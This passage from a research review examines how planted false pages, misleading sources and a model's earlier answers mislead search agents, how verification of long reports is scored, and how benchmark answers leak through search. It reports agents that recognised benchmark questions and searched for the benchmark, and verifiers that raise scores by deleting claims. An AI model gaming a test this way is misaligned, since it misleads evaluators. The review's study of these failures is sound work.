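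Shorter searches are only part of the explanation. Of the 16 runs that retrieved a complete chain despite the false page, at least 10 still ended with the false answer. When GPT-5.4 received every record at once instead of searching, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page. With the false page included, it solved 91 and chose the false answer in only 8.

Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which the page had misled the agent, so the model could resolve the conflict on most of them when it had all the evidence together. It seems to have more trouble when the same records arrive over several searches, mixed with unrelated text. But sixteen runs is a small sample, and the agent may have searched longest on the tasks it found hardest.

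Three trajectories that the researchers picked out show different ways to fail:

- In one, GPT-5.4 had to find a code name. Its two searches returned the same five documents, which did not settle the question. It stopped there and gave the false answer.
- In another, the right branch office needed a battery that was online in June. A retrieved record listed the battery at the Brookmere branch as under maintenance, but the agent still answered "Brookmere".
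- In the third, the records showed by the seventh search that Palisade Coatings met every condition. They also showed that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late shipment again, and the agent answered "Rook Machining".

The agent used nine searches in the third run but had needed only five to solve the same task without the false page, so telling it to search more would have been the wrong fix.

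### Errors before and after a refutation

*DRNoise* separates these failures with a formula. It starts when the agent has seen the false page but no record that disproves it. Three probabilities then matter:

- r is the chance that the agent retrieves a refutation before it stops.
- δ₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer if it has not retrieved one.
- δ₁ is the chance that it gives the false answer even though it has.

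The overall chance of the false answer is

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Suppose r = 0.4, δ₀ = 0.95 and δ₁ = 0.2. Then d = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65, and most false answers come from runs that never found a refutation. Doubling r to 0.8 would lower d to 0.35, while making the agent act on every refutation it finds (δ₁ = 0) would lower it only to 0.57. But if r were already 0.9, the two terms would be 0.095 and 0.18, and better use of the evidence would help more than further searching.

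A second formula shows how a small tendency to stop adds up. Suppose a refutation takes m stages, each search completes one stage, and the agent has a chance s of stopping before each search. If it always gives the false answer when it stops early and never gives it after finishing, then

d = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of three stages, it finishes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of error is 48.8%. With six stages, the chance of error would be 73.8%.

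Failed searches make this worse because they give the agent more opportunities to stop. If each search had only a 50% chance of completing a stage, the three-stage agent would give the false answer 70.4% of the time even with an unlimited budget, because a larger budget doesn't help once the agent has stopped.

In this model, only the false page makes the agent stop early. The same agent would score 100% without the page, so a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark would not reveal this weakness. The 48.8% is an illustration, because the researchers did not estimate s for any real agent. The Rook Machining run also contradicts the model's assumption that an agent never gives the false answer after a refutation.

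### What an instruction to verify changes

The researchers also tried adding instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. The last column again covers the 81 tasks it had solved without the false page.

| Added instruction | Right answers out of 100 | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Make sure the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28 | 69.1% |
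| Check any answer from a summary against the underlying records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two separate records, not summaries | 64 | 21.0% |

An agent could follow the general instruction exactly and still be wrong, because the instruction is to check whether the retrieved documents support the answer, and the trade-magazine review does support "Orison". The 16-point gain may also be slightly overstated, because GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% over three runs without any added instruction.

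The other two instructions worked much better, but the people who wrote them knew what the trap was. Both tell the agent to trust records over summaries, which is the right policy on every task in this test. But on the web, an official total can be more reliable than an agent's own count from incomplete records. The researchers therefore present the two instructions as a test of whether the model can recover, not as a general defence.

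FineVerify and HALT may have the same weakness. The review supports both conditions in the supplier question, so it could earn "Orison" a perfect score in FineVerify or complete HALT's list of claims, and either result would end the search. Nobody has tested either system on *DRNoise*. A verifier would probably do better if it also searched for evidence against the candidate, such as a late Orison shipment. DeepVerifier comes closer to this by asking narrow questions about particular sources.

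Much of the damage occurs because the false page states its answer directly, while the right answer has to be pieced together from a chain of evidence. When the researchers replaced one chain with a page that gave the right answer directly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks despite the false page. The presentation of the false claim mattered less. The agent solved 35 tasks when the claim appeared as a hedged, anonymous forum post, but an official-looking audit report misled it about as often as the trade magazine did.

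### Other kinds of conflicting sources

An agent can give a wrong answer even when true articles outnumber false ones. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents on 15,476 generated articles about invented events, with several articles supporting each true claim. Putting one false article at the top of the agent's first search results reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it had no limit on searching or reading. The agents tested rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they remained confident when they were wrong. This is a problem for methods that choose the answer with the highest stated confidence.

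Extra text alone does little harm. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Filler and irrelevant passages changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception.

Agents are also more likely to endorse a false conclusion when the false documents arrive late in their research. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, inserted false documents while agents were researching long reports. On average, 40.5% of the reports endorsed the false conclusion when the documents were there from the start, compared with 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its final text. When a false document arrives early, later searches have time to displace it.

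Zhu and colleagues kept only misleading documents that five models with search access had each rejected when asked to check them. Three of those models then powered the agents that adopted the false conclusions. Like GPT-5.4, these models could judge the evidence but often did not do so during a longer task.

Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim lowered adoption from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The checker searched the same collection, including the false documents, so it could find the original mistake again and treat it as confirmation.

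An accurate page can mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question. For example, an agent looking for the official Best Picture winner at the Oscars may find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added pages of this kind in tests of three models on four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at most. In one case it rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one run Gemini 3 Flash used the answer to the similar question as a clue.

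Zhang and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and state exactly what each piece of evidence supports. The share of runs that gave the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so many of the runs that avoided this mistake probably made a different one.

### A model's own earlier answer

A wrong answer from earlier in the conversation can mislead a model, as a false page can. Pagadala and colleagues asked four openly available models BrowseComp-Plus questions without giving them any sources, and collected the wrong answers. They then showed each wrong answer to the model that had produced it, along with passages containing the right answer, and asked for a final answer. The models could not search, so this part of the study tested only how they used evidence.

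In one version, the earlier answer appeared as the model's own confident statement. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same passages and no earlier answer.

| Model | Questions | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
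| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Nemotron lost 102 right answers and gained 18 under the confident wording. The other three models hardly changed, so a model's tendency to keep its own wrong answers may depend more on its training than on anything all language models share.

When the user insisted, gpt-oss failed to give the right answer on 67 questions it had otherwise answered correctly. It abstained on 34 of them and repeated the wrong answer on only 19. The user had asked for confirmation, so some of the abstentions may have been refusals to confirm a wrong answer. Those refusals would be reasonable, but they would still leave the user without the right answer.

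Earlier answers had more influence when the supplied text did not contain the right answer. Gemma abstained on 383 such questions when the prompt included no earlier answer. When the prompt included a confident earlier answer, Gemma repeated it on 160 of those 383. A verification loop that keeps the candidate answer in the agent's memory could cause the same problem, because the agent may repeat the candidate after a failed search and appear to confirm it. Leaving the draft out of the prompt, as Chain-of-Verification does, avoids some of this.

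Instructions helped less. In a smaller study, Pagadala and colleagues told models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and compare it with the evidence. Half of the 72 tests lacked the decisive evidence, so a model could expect to get at most about 36 right. Nemotron got 29 right with the instruction and 31 without it, and Qwen3.5 got 33 either way.

An agent's earlier actions can also hinder it. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that agents tend to open pages from their own searches even when the summaries show the search was unproductive.

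Grading errors can create a false effect of this kind. In a separate test by Pagadala and colleagues, a small model answered every question correctly, but the grading program marked 154 of 400 answers right when the model had not seen an earlier answer and none of 400 when it had. The prompt asked for a source label, which the program treated as part of the answer, and the model added the label more often after seeing an earlier answer.

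### From a search result to an answer

The same researchers ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. Each search listed five pages with a title and a short preview, and the agent had to open a page to read more. Listing 20 pages instead of five raised recall of the right pages by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0, so a useful gain is still possible. The agents did not open the right page more often, so they saw many of the additional right pages only as a title and preview.

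Pagadala and colleagues then helped the agents more directly on 25 or 26 selected questions. The table gives the gain in accuracy over unaided search, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Help given | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right page at the top of the first results | 10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) | 22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) |
| Decisive passage in the prompt | 26.0 (10.0 to 42.0) | 57.1 (42.6 to 70.0) |

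When the right page was at the top of the search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs, so better ranking would not fix the remaining runs. A system could open the top pages automatically or show longer extracts, though both would give the agent more text to read.

With a search tool, Nemotron had trouble answering even when the passage was in its prompt. The 19 unfinished runs out of 51 mentioned earlier were Nemotron's, and in each it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds. Given the same passages without a search tool, it answered correctly 93 of 104 times. Having the tool seems to have made it worse at using the passages it already had. A rule that stops the agent once the evidence is complete, like HALT's, might help, but the researchers did not test one.

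The set-up may also have contributed, because the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning for these runs and capped most replies at 4,096 tokens. In other runs, with reasoning on for Nemotron and a higher cap, a hesitant earlier guess still made the models more likely to give the same wrong answer. Such repeats rose from 3% to 21% of all 100 questions for Nemotron and from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5.

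None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the guess had retrieved the right page. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated it had retrieved the page, but only three had opened it. On those questions, Nemotron needed better searches, while Qwen3.5 mostly needed to open pages it had already found.

### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

Misleading pages like those in *DRNoise* are probably uncommon in ordinary search results. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts read the results for 458 queries, mostly the top ten from Google.

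| What the experts found | Queries |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that are compatible | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

If 5 in 458 questions led an agent to a page as damaging as those in *DRNoise*, a loss of 66 to 88 points on those questions would lower overall accuracy by one point or less, which would be hard to detect on a typical benchmark. This is only a rough guide, because Cattan and colleagues chose queries likely to produce conflicts, not a representative sample of what people search for.

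The average also doesn't show which topics carry the most risk. A company that wants agents to recommend its product can write a page for exactly that query, so some topics could attract many such pages. Pages can become outdated without any such motive, and the experts found outdated pages twelve times as often as misinformation. Outdated pages resemble the true but misplaced pages in *Lazy Grounding*. The average effect of those misplaced pages, about 6 points, is probably a better guide to everyday conflicts than a loss of 66 points.

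*DRNoise* is also unusual because the correct answer has to be pieced together from different records, while the wrong one is stated in a single sentence. Many pages usually state a well-known fact directly, and GPT-5.4 did much better when even one page gave the right answer. The test is closer to work such as auditing or checking a company's accounts, where the answer often has to come from records and a confident summary may be wrong.

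Real search results can lower a model's accuracy even when no page has been planted. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results. On 254 of them, giving DeepSeek-R1 search results lowered its accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 34.7% when the results conflicted and 30.0% when none of them contained the answer, so missing evidence was at least as harmful as conflict. The researchers revised the questions until several models failed, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary searches go wrong.

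The choice of models also limits the findings. The four in the study by Pagadala and colleagues are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the largest effect came from one of them. *DRNoise* used stronger models, but none of those that led BrowseComp in late 2026. On the 111 hardest questions in *SealQA*, o3 scored 14.4% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, so newer models may handle poor search results better. But Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after the questions were public and could not rule out that it had seen them.

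## Checking the claims in long reports

A search agent's report can contain hundreds of claims, some supported and some not, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong like a short answer. Researchers instead label each claim and report the share that sources support. Checking can raise this share by correcting claims or by deleting them. The share also doesn't measure accuracy directly, because a supported claim can still be false.

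### How a report gets its score

Most scoring programs work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the report into claims, usually with one fact in each.
2. The program fetches the pages that the report cites for a claim, or searches for other evidence.
3. A judge model compares the claim with this evidence and labels it, for example as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

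The choice of total matters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use two. If S is the number of supported claims, C the number with a citation and E the number of all claims, then

citation faithfulness = S/C

claim groundedness = S/E

On one set of questions, OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 63.6% on the first measure and 28.8% on the second. The gap implies that fewer than half of its claims had a citation.

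The score also depends on how a program splits the text. Suppose a sentence in a report states that a museum opened in 1931, holds 40,000 objects and charges no entry fee, and only the claim about the fee lacks support. The sentence gets two out of three if the program scores each fact separately, but fails if the program scores it as a whole.

### Supported claims and true claims

A claim can be true even if the page it cites doesn't support it. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, often give temperatures from a live weather feed and cite a weather page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, fetched such pages hours or days later, when the figures had changed. The temperature may have been right when Google displayed it, but the page no longer supported it. Mostly for this reason, only 48% of claims on climate topics counted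 as supported.

A claim can also be false even when a source supports it, because an assistant can accurately copy a summary that contains mistakes. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an appendix of experimental results that an AI assistant compiled. The researchers checked it against documents such as the project's lab book and concluded that the data were correct. Months later, they checked the original logs and found errors that the earlier comparison had missed.

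Checking a report against its own citations can't catch errors in the cited sources, however many times an agent repeats the check. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore assesses citation support and factual correctness separately. Its judge first decides whether the original citation supports a claim and is not allowed to change that verdict later. The judge then looks at new evidence on whether the claim is correct. A page that fails to load does not count as a factual error.

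### Raising the score by deleting claims

Suppose sources support 40 of a report's 50 claims, so the report scores 80%. A verifier then cuts it to 30 claims, of which 27 are supported. The score rises to 90%, although the report has lost 13 supported claims.

One remedy is to measure recall, which is the number of supported claims in the report divided by K, the number a reader could expect. Recall is capped at 100%. F1 then combines recall (R) with the share of claims that are supported (P) as 2PR/(P + R).

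| Report | Supported | Unsupported | Share supported | F1 if K = 40 | F1 if K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| After deletions | 27 | 3 | 90% | 77% | 95% |

When the number of expected facts, K, is 40, the deletions do more harm than good, but when K is 25, the shorter report scores higher because it still has enough facts and has fewer errors. The ranking changes at a K of about 31, so whoever sets K can decide which report scores higher.

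Counting facts also ignores which ones matter. Chen and colleagues use lists of points that experts consider necessary for each question. Each point has a weight w, and a judge gives it a score s of 1 if the report covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all:

coverage = Σws / Σw

A report that fully covers a point of weight 3, partly covers one of weight 2 and omits one of weight 1 scores (3 + 1)/6, or 67%. This measure would reveal the loss of an important fact. But the judge looks only at what the report contains, so an unsupported claim can earn full marks for coverage, and the two scores therefore need to appear together.

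Human reviewers use deletion as one tool among several. For *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that screens companies for investors, two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found 202 (84.2%) fully supported. They made 29 corrections:

- They qualified 12 claims that were overstated or only partly supported.
- They removed or replaced 8 unsupported claims.
- They added 6 important issues that the reports had omitted.
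- They repaired 3 citations.

Deleting those 8 unsupported claims would have raised the share to 87.1%. Adding the missing issues may have helped an investor more, but it would barely have changed the score. Qualifying a claim can also raise the score, since a vaguer statement is easier to support.

### What web search leaves unsupported

Searching before writing removes many unsupported claims, but far from all. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 difficult opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and tested models on 500 of them. Each conversation had two follow-up questions, and the models had to cite sources. The judge read the full text of the cited pages, including PDFs, and failed a claim if the reference was wrong or did not contain what the model attributed to it.

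The table gives failure rates for the two models tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
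| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but with search Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 on law. The averages combine two measures. In programming, the rate is the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call, while in the other fields it is the share of individual claims that fail.

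On the research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the sources still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. An agent that cannot open a paper can cite it correctly and still have to guess at its details.

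These results compare search with no search and do not test a separate checking step, whether done once or repeatedly. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure. The questions are deliberately hard, and newer models have since replaced the two tested here.

The judge sampled up to five claims from each response in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that this reduces the advantage of writing fewer claims. The cap stops long answers from dominating the total, but a model that wrote only a few safe claims would still score well because the score doesn't penalise omissions.

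### One in nine claims in AI Overviews

In their study of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues measured support in a system that Google reports has more than two billion users. They entered 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that its overview cited. It found that 10,816 claims, or 11.0%, lacked consistent support, which is about one in nine:

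- For 6,840 claims, no cited page mentioned the fact.
- For 2,609, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1,367, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

This rate measures how often claims lacked support, not how often they were false. The program did not read social media or video pages, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every such claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The changing weather pages also inflate the rate. But the average overview had about 13 claims, so even a small rate per claim left 58% of overviews with at least one unsupported claim.

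In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied overviews for 3,481 health questions. They estimated that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%), much less than the 94.8% in the health category of the earlier study.

The two studies used different methods, so Google's overviews may not have become worse between them. Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written for testing medical chatbots, while the other team used popular searches. The judge models and the tests of support also differed. Agnoli and colleagues compared a statement with the pages cited for it, whereas the other team accepted support from any page that the overview cited. Rates of support from two studies are comparable only if the questions, judge model and test of support all match.

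The health study also found almost no correlation (0.01) between an overview's support and its combined score for accuracy and completeness, which was based on lists of what physicians would want in a good answer. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Errors in the automatic labels could hide a weak correlation. But 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, which a check of existing claims would not detect.

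### How DeepFact looks beyond the citations

A verifier that only reads the cited pages misses uncited claims, and it misses evidence that a cited source is outdated or disputed. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built one that searches more widely. Suppose a report claims that a filter removes 95% of the lead from drinking water, and cites one laboratory study. The verifier, DeepFact-Eval, would work like this:

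1. It reads the whole report to establish which filter the sentence refers to.
2. It writes several different queries, for instance for field trials and reviews as well as the cited study.
3. It retrieves documents through Google and summarises them.
4. It asks each document narrow questions that the summary may not answer, such as how acidic the test water was.
5. If the evidence is insufficient and budget remains, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

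The team tested it on 621 sentences from 15 research reports. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part was contradicted or inconclusive. All the verifiers in the table used GPT-4.1. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE are earlier fact-checkers that rely on short extracts from search results, and GPT-Researcher is a report-writing agent that the team adapted for checking.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
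|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

These figures imply that about 61% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have beaten all three earlier fact-checkers. Those fact-checkers often rejected a claim because no short extract confirmed it. GPT-Researcher instead accepted more than three quarters of the unsupported claims. Giving it a larger search budget lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%.

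At these error rates, even a poor verifier can improve a report's score. Deleting every claim that VeriScore rejects from the report with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims would leave about 15 supported and 2 unsupported. The supported share would rise from 80% to about 87%, but the report would lose about 25 supported claims. Deleting the claims that DeepFact-Eval rejects would leave about 35 supported and 2 unsupported, for a supported share of 94%.

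DeepFact-Eval is expensive, however, at $1.16 per claim. Checking a report with 200 claims once would cost $232. Checking the claims in groups of ten would reduce that to $42 but lower accuracy by 7 points.

### Experts before and after a challenge

Testing verifiers requires correctly labelled claims, and experts proved unreliable at labelling them. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among those to be checked, and the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

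That figure mainly shows how easily experts miss a plausible error, not how accurate they are on ordinary claims. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, and the experts missed at least 33 of them. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

The experts then reviewed their labels in three rounds. In each round, a verifier challenged the labels it disagreed with and supplied evidence, and the experts changed a label only if the new evidence was stronger. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

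The first round shows what the challenges did. The verifier, a general-purpose agent called SmolAgents, was right on 104 of the 143 claims, and the experts had been right on 87. Afterwards they were right on 115, more than either had managed alone:

| First labels | Claims | Right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and verifier both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
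| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most good challenges and resisted most bad ones, but the review corrected none of the errors that an expert and the verifier shared.

Fixed human labels can hide progress. If 10% of the labels in a supported-or-unsupported test are wrong at random, a perfect verifier scores 90%, and measured gains shrink as they do with a grader that makes random mistakes. Label errors are rarely random, though. If the experts who label the claims overlook the same subtle mistakes as an older verifier, a better verifier that catches those mistakes can score lower than the older one.

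Revising the labels may also have biased them towards DeepFact-Eval's way of judging evidence, because DeepFact-Eval made the challenges in the second and third rounds. SAFE, VeriScore and GPT-Researcher were not used to challenge labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drift and plan further expert reviews. They also report that no competing verifier beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, whose answers did not depend on the challenges, so the revisions probably do not explain all of its lead.

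The verifier's results on older benchmarks call for similar caution. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its accuracy was 84.6% with the original labels and an estimated 94.7% after the team reviewed the cases where the verifier and the labels disagreed. Reviewing only those cases can raise a score but never lower it, because cases where the verifier agreed with a wrong label still count as correct.

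### Errors of searching and errors of judgement

When a verifier gives a wrong verdict, it may have missed the evidence or misread it. To find out which had happened, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each stage in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They checked 293 short claims with the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which collects real claims that fact-checkers have examined.

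The first test made searching easy by using small collections built from the known evidence. One search gave the model all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those 228 claims wrong. In 56 of these cases the model had all the evidence, so more searching could not have supplied anything missing.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence stating the opposite, and the model correctly concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported this verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

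Such rules changed 24 verdicts, which made 10 correct ones wrong and 5 wrong ones correct. The most harmful rule required extra proof for any claim that reported what someone had said. It was triggered by reporting verbs, so it also applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", where "states" is a noun.

The team then repeated the test with about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, large collections of archived web pages. The accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. The table compares a single search with three methods that search further.

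| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | About 1 |
| Search again if evidence seems insufficient | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Plan questions and search for each | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Agent chooses its own searches | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

None of these differences is statistically clear. Rerunning the one-search method changed 32 of its 293 verdicts. In a later run with less random variation, searching again when evidence seemed insufficient corrected 7 verdicts and made 1 correct verdict wrong, which suggests a small benefit. The agent did no better on 714 new Wikipedia claims, where it corrected 75 verdicts and made 86 correct ones wrong, using almost nine model calls per claim. The 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.1 points.

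These results come from a small model and mostly simple claims, so they do not contradict DeepFact's gains with GPT-4.1 on research reports. But GPT-Researcher did not benefit from a larger search budget either. Huang and colleagues attribute DeepFact-Eval's lead to its narrow questions about details in each document, which address reading the evidence as well as searching for it.

### Tests on finished reports

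Few controlled studies test whether checking reduces errors in a finished report. Three papers from 2026 compare reports with and without a review of the completed draft. In each, the agent reviewed the draft only once, so none measures whether repeated rounds of source checking reduce errors further.

In the least structured test, Chen and colleagues told four source-citing agents to reflect on their reports and revise them. Citation faithfulness fell for every agent on all three sets of questions. It fell by 2.4 to 10.3 points for three of the agents and by 56 to 67 points for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, a drop so large that lost or broken citations may be part of the cause. Because the instruction did not mention sources, the result is stronger evidence against open-ended self-review than against checking each claim.

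*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tested how feedback on citations affects a model's reports about Chinese law. The model revised its reports on the same 72 tasks with two kinds of feedback. The first covered only whether the cited sources existed, and the second also covered whether the report described them correctly and whether they supported its claims. The score for trustworthy citations was 0.74 without revision, 0.81 with the first kind of feedback and 0.89 with the second. Part of the gain came from deleting material, since the amount of supporting evidence fell while coverage stayed about the same. The score also used the same kinds of check as the feedback, which favours the revised reports.

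In the third test, by Zhu and colleagues, a second agent searched for evidence on each important claim in a report. It then kept supported claims, corrected contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest. This reduced how often reports endorsed a planted false conclusion, but that result does not show how many other claims the agent improved or damaged.

Other systems have a checking step, but their tests do not isolate its effect on the finished text. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) tested its system without the verifier. Only 68 of 100 tasks then produced a report, and those reports had less reliable citations. The verifier also supervised planning and research, so removing it affected much more than the final check. In *KAPPA* (2026), a system that reviews proofs in statistics papers, a fact-checking step found 14 to 25 errors in each of five reports. Some were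 serious, such as advice attributed to a review that had never given it. The paper did not compare this step with another way of revising the reports.

Checking before the writing starts may work better, since one wrong finding can misdirect everything that follows. *PANINI-DR* (2026) tested this on short-answer questions. Checking findings before the agent reused them raised accuracy on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions from 57.3% to 73.3%. It also raised the typical amount of text the model read from about 450,000 tokens to more than a million, partly because failed checks led to more research. Testing the agent without checks but with the same reading budget would show how much of the 16-point gain came from the checks.

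## Benchmark answers that leak through search

An agent that checks its answers usually searches more, so it has more chances to find the benchmark's answers online. Researchers post test sets on the internet, and papers, evaluation logs and discussion pages repeat the questions. NIST, the US standards institute, names internet access as a common cause of such leakage. Leakage through search is separate from training data contamination, in which a model saw the answers during training.

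### Why more searching raises the risk

Suppose each search has a 0.05% chance of showing the answer. The chance that at least one of n searches shows it is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

If a single pass makes 20 searches per question and a checking loop makes 200, the agent would find the leaked answer to 1.0% of questions in a single pass and 9.5% with the loop. That is 8.5 more questions in every hundred. If the agent copies every answer it finds, and would otherwise have got half of those extra questions wrong, the loop raises its score by about 4 percentage points without being any better at checking.

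A verifier's searches may be more likely than an agent's first searches to find a leaked answer, because they often combine clues from the question with a candidate answer, and a page that reprints the question with its answer contains both. Such a page also shows which candidates to reject, so it can serve the same purpose as the answer keys in the 2023 self-correction experiments.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Tongyi DeepResearch came across answers while working on six sets of medical questions. The share of steps that showed a question together with its answer ranged from 0.1% on MedXpertQA to 2.3% on MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian entrance exams. On MedMCQA, the agent saw the answers to 24% of the questions. If leaks were independent across steps, an agent taking 16 steps, about the average for that set,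 would have seen the answers to 31%. Leaks cluster on widely copied questions, so extra searches add somewhat less exposure than this calculation predicts.

The chance that a search turns up a leaked answer can also rise during a run. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that said a question probably came from a benchmark and then searched for that benchmark.

### The Scale AI study

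*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's Sonar agents. It counted a run as affected if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

| Benchmark | Runs per agent | Affected runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) | 2,500 | 80–86 | 3.4% |
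| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4,326 | 43–52 | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, four runs per question) | 1,792 | 34–74 | 1.9–4.2% |

The abstract's figure of about 3% therefore fits Humanity's Last Exam but is too high for SimpleQA.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again, accuracy fell by about 15%. This is better evidence than a comparison with the unaffected questions, which may be easier or harder. On GPQA, for example, the agents did no better on affected questions than on the rest, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the affected ones.

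The leaks have little effect on a benchmark's overall score. If the 15% figure is in percentage points, they added about 0.5 points to the scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

That estimate covers only copies on one site that have the benchmark's name in their web address. In another test, the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. Leaks on other sites could explain part of the fall, but the filter also removed ordinary newer pages that might have helped.

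Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests. Han and colleagues suspect those companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Later agents from Anthropic and Google encountered leaked answers.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

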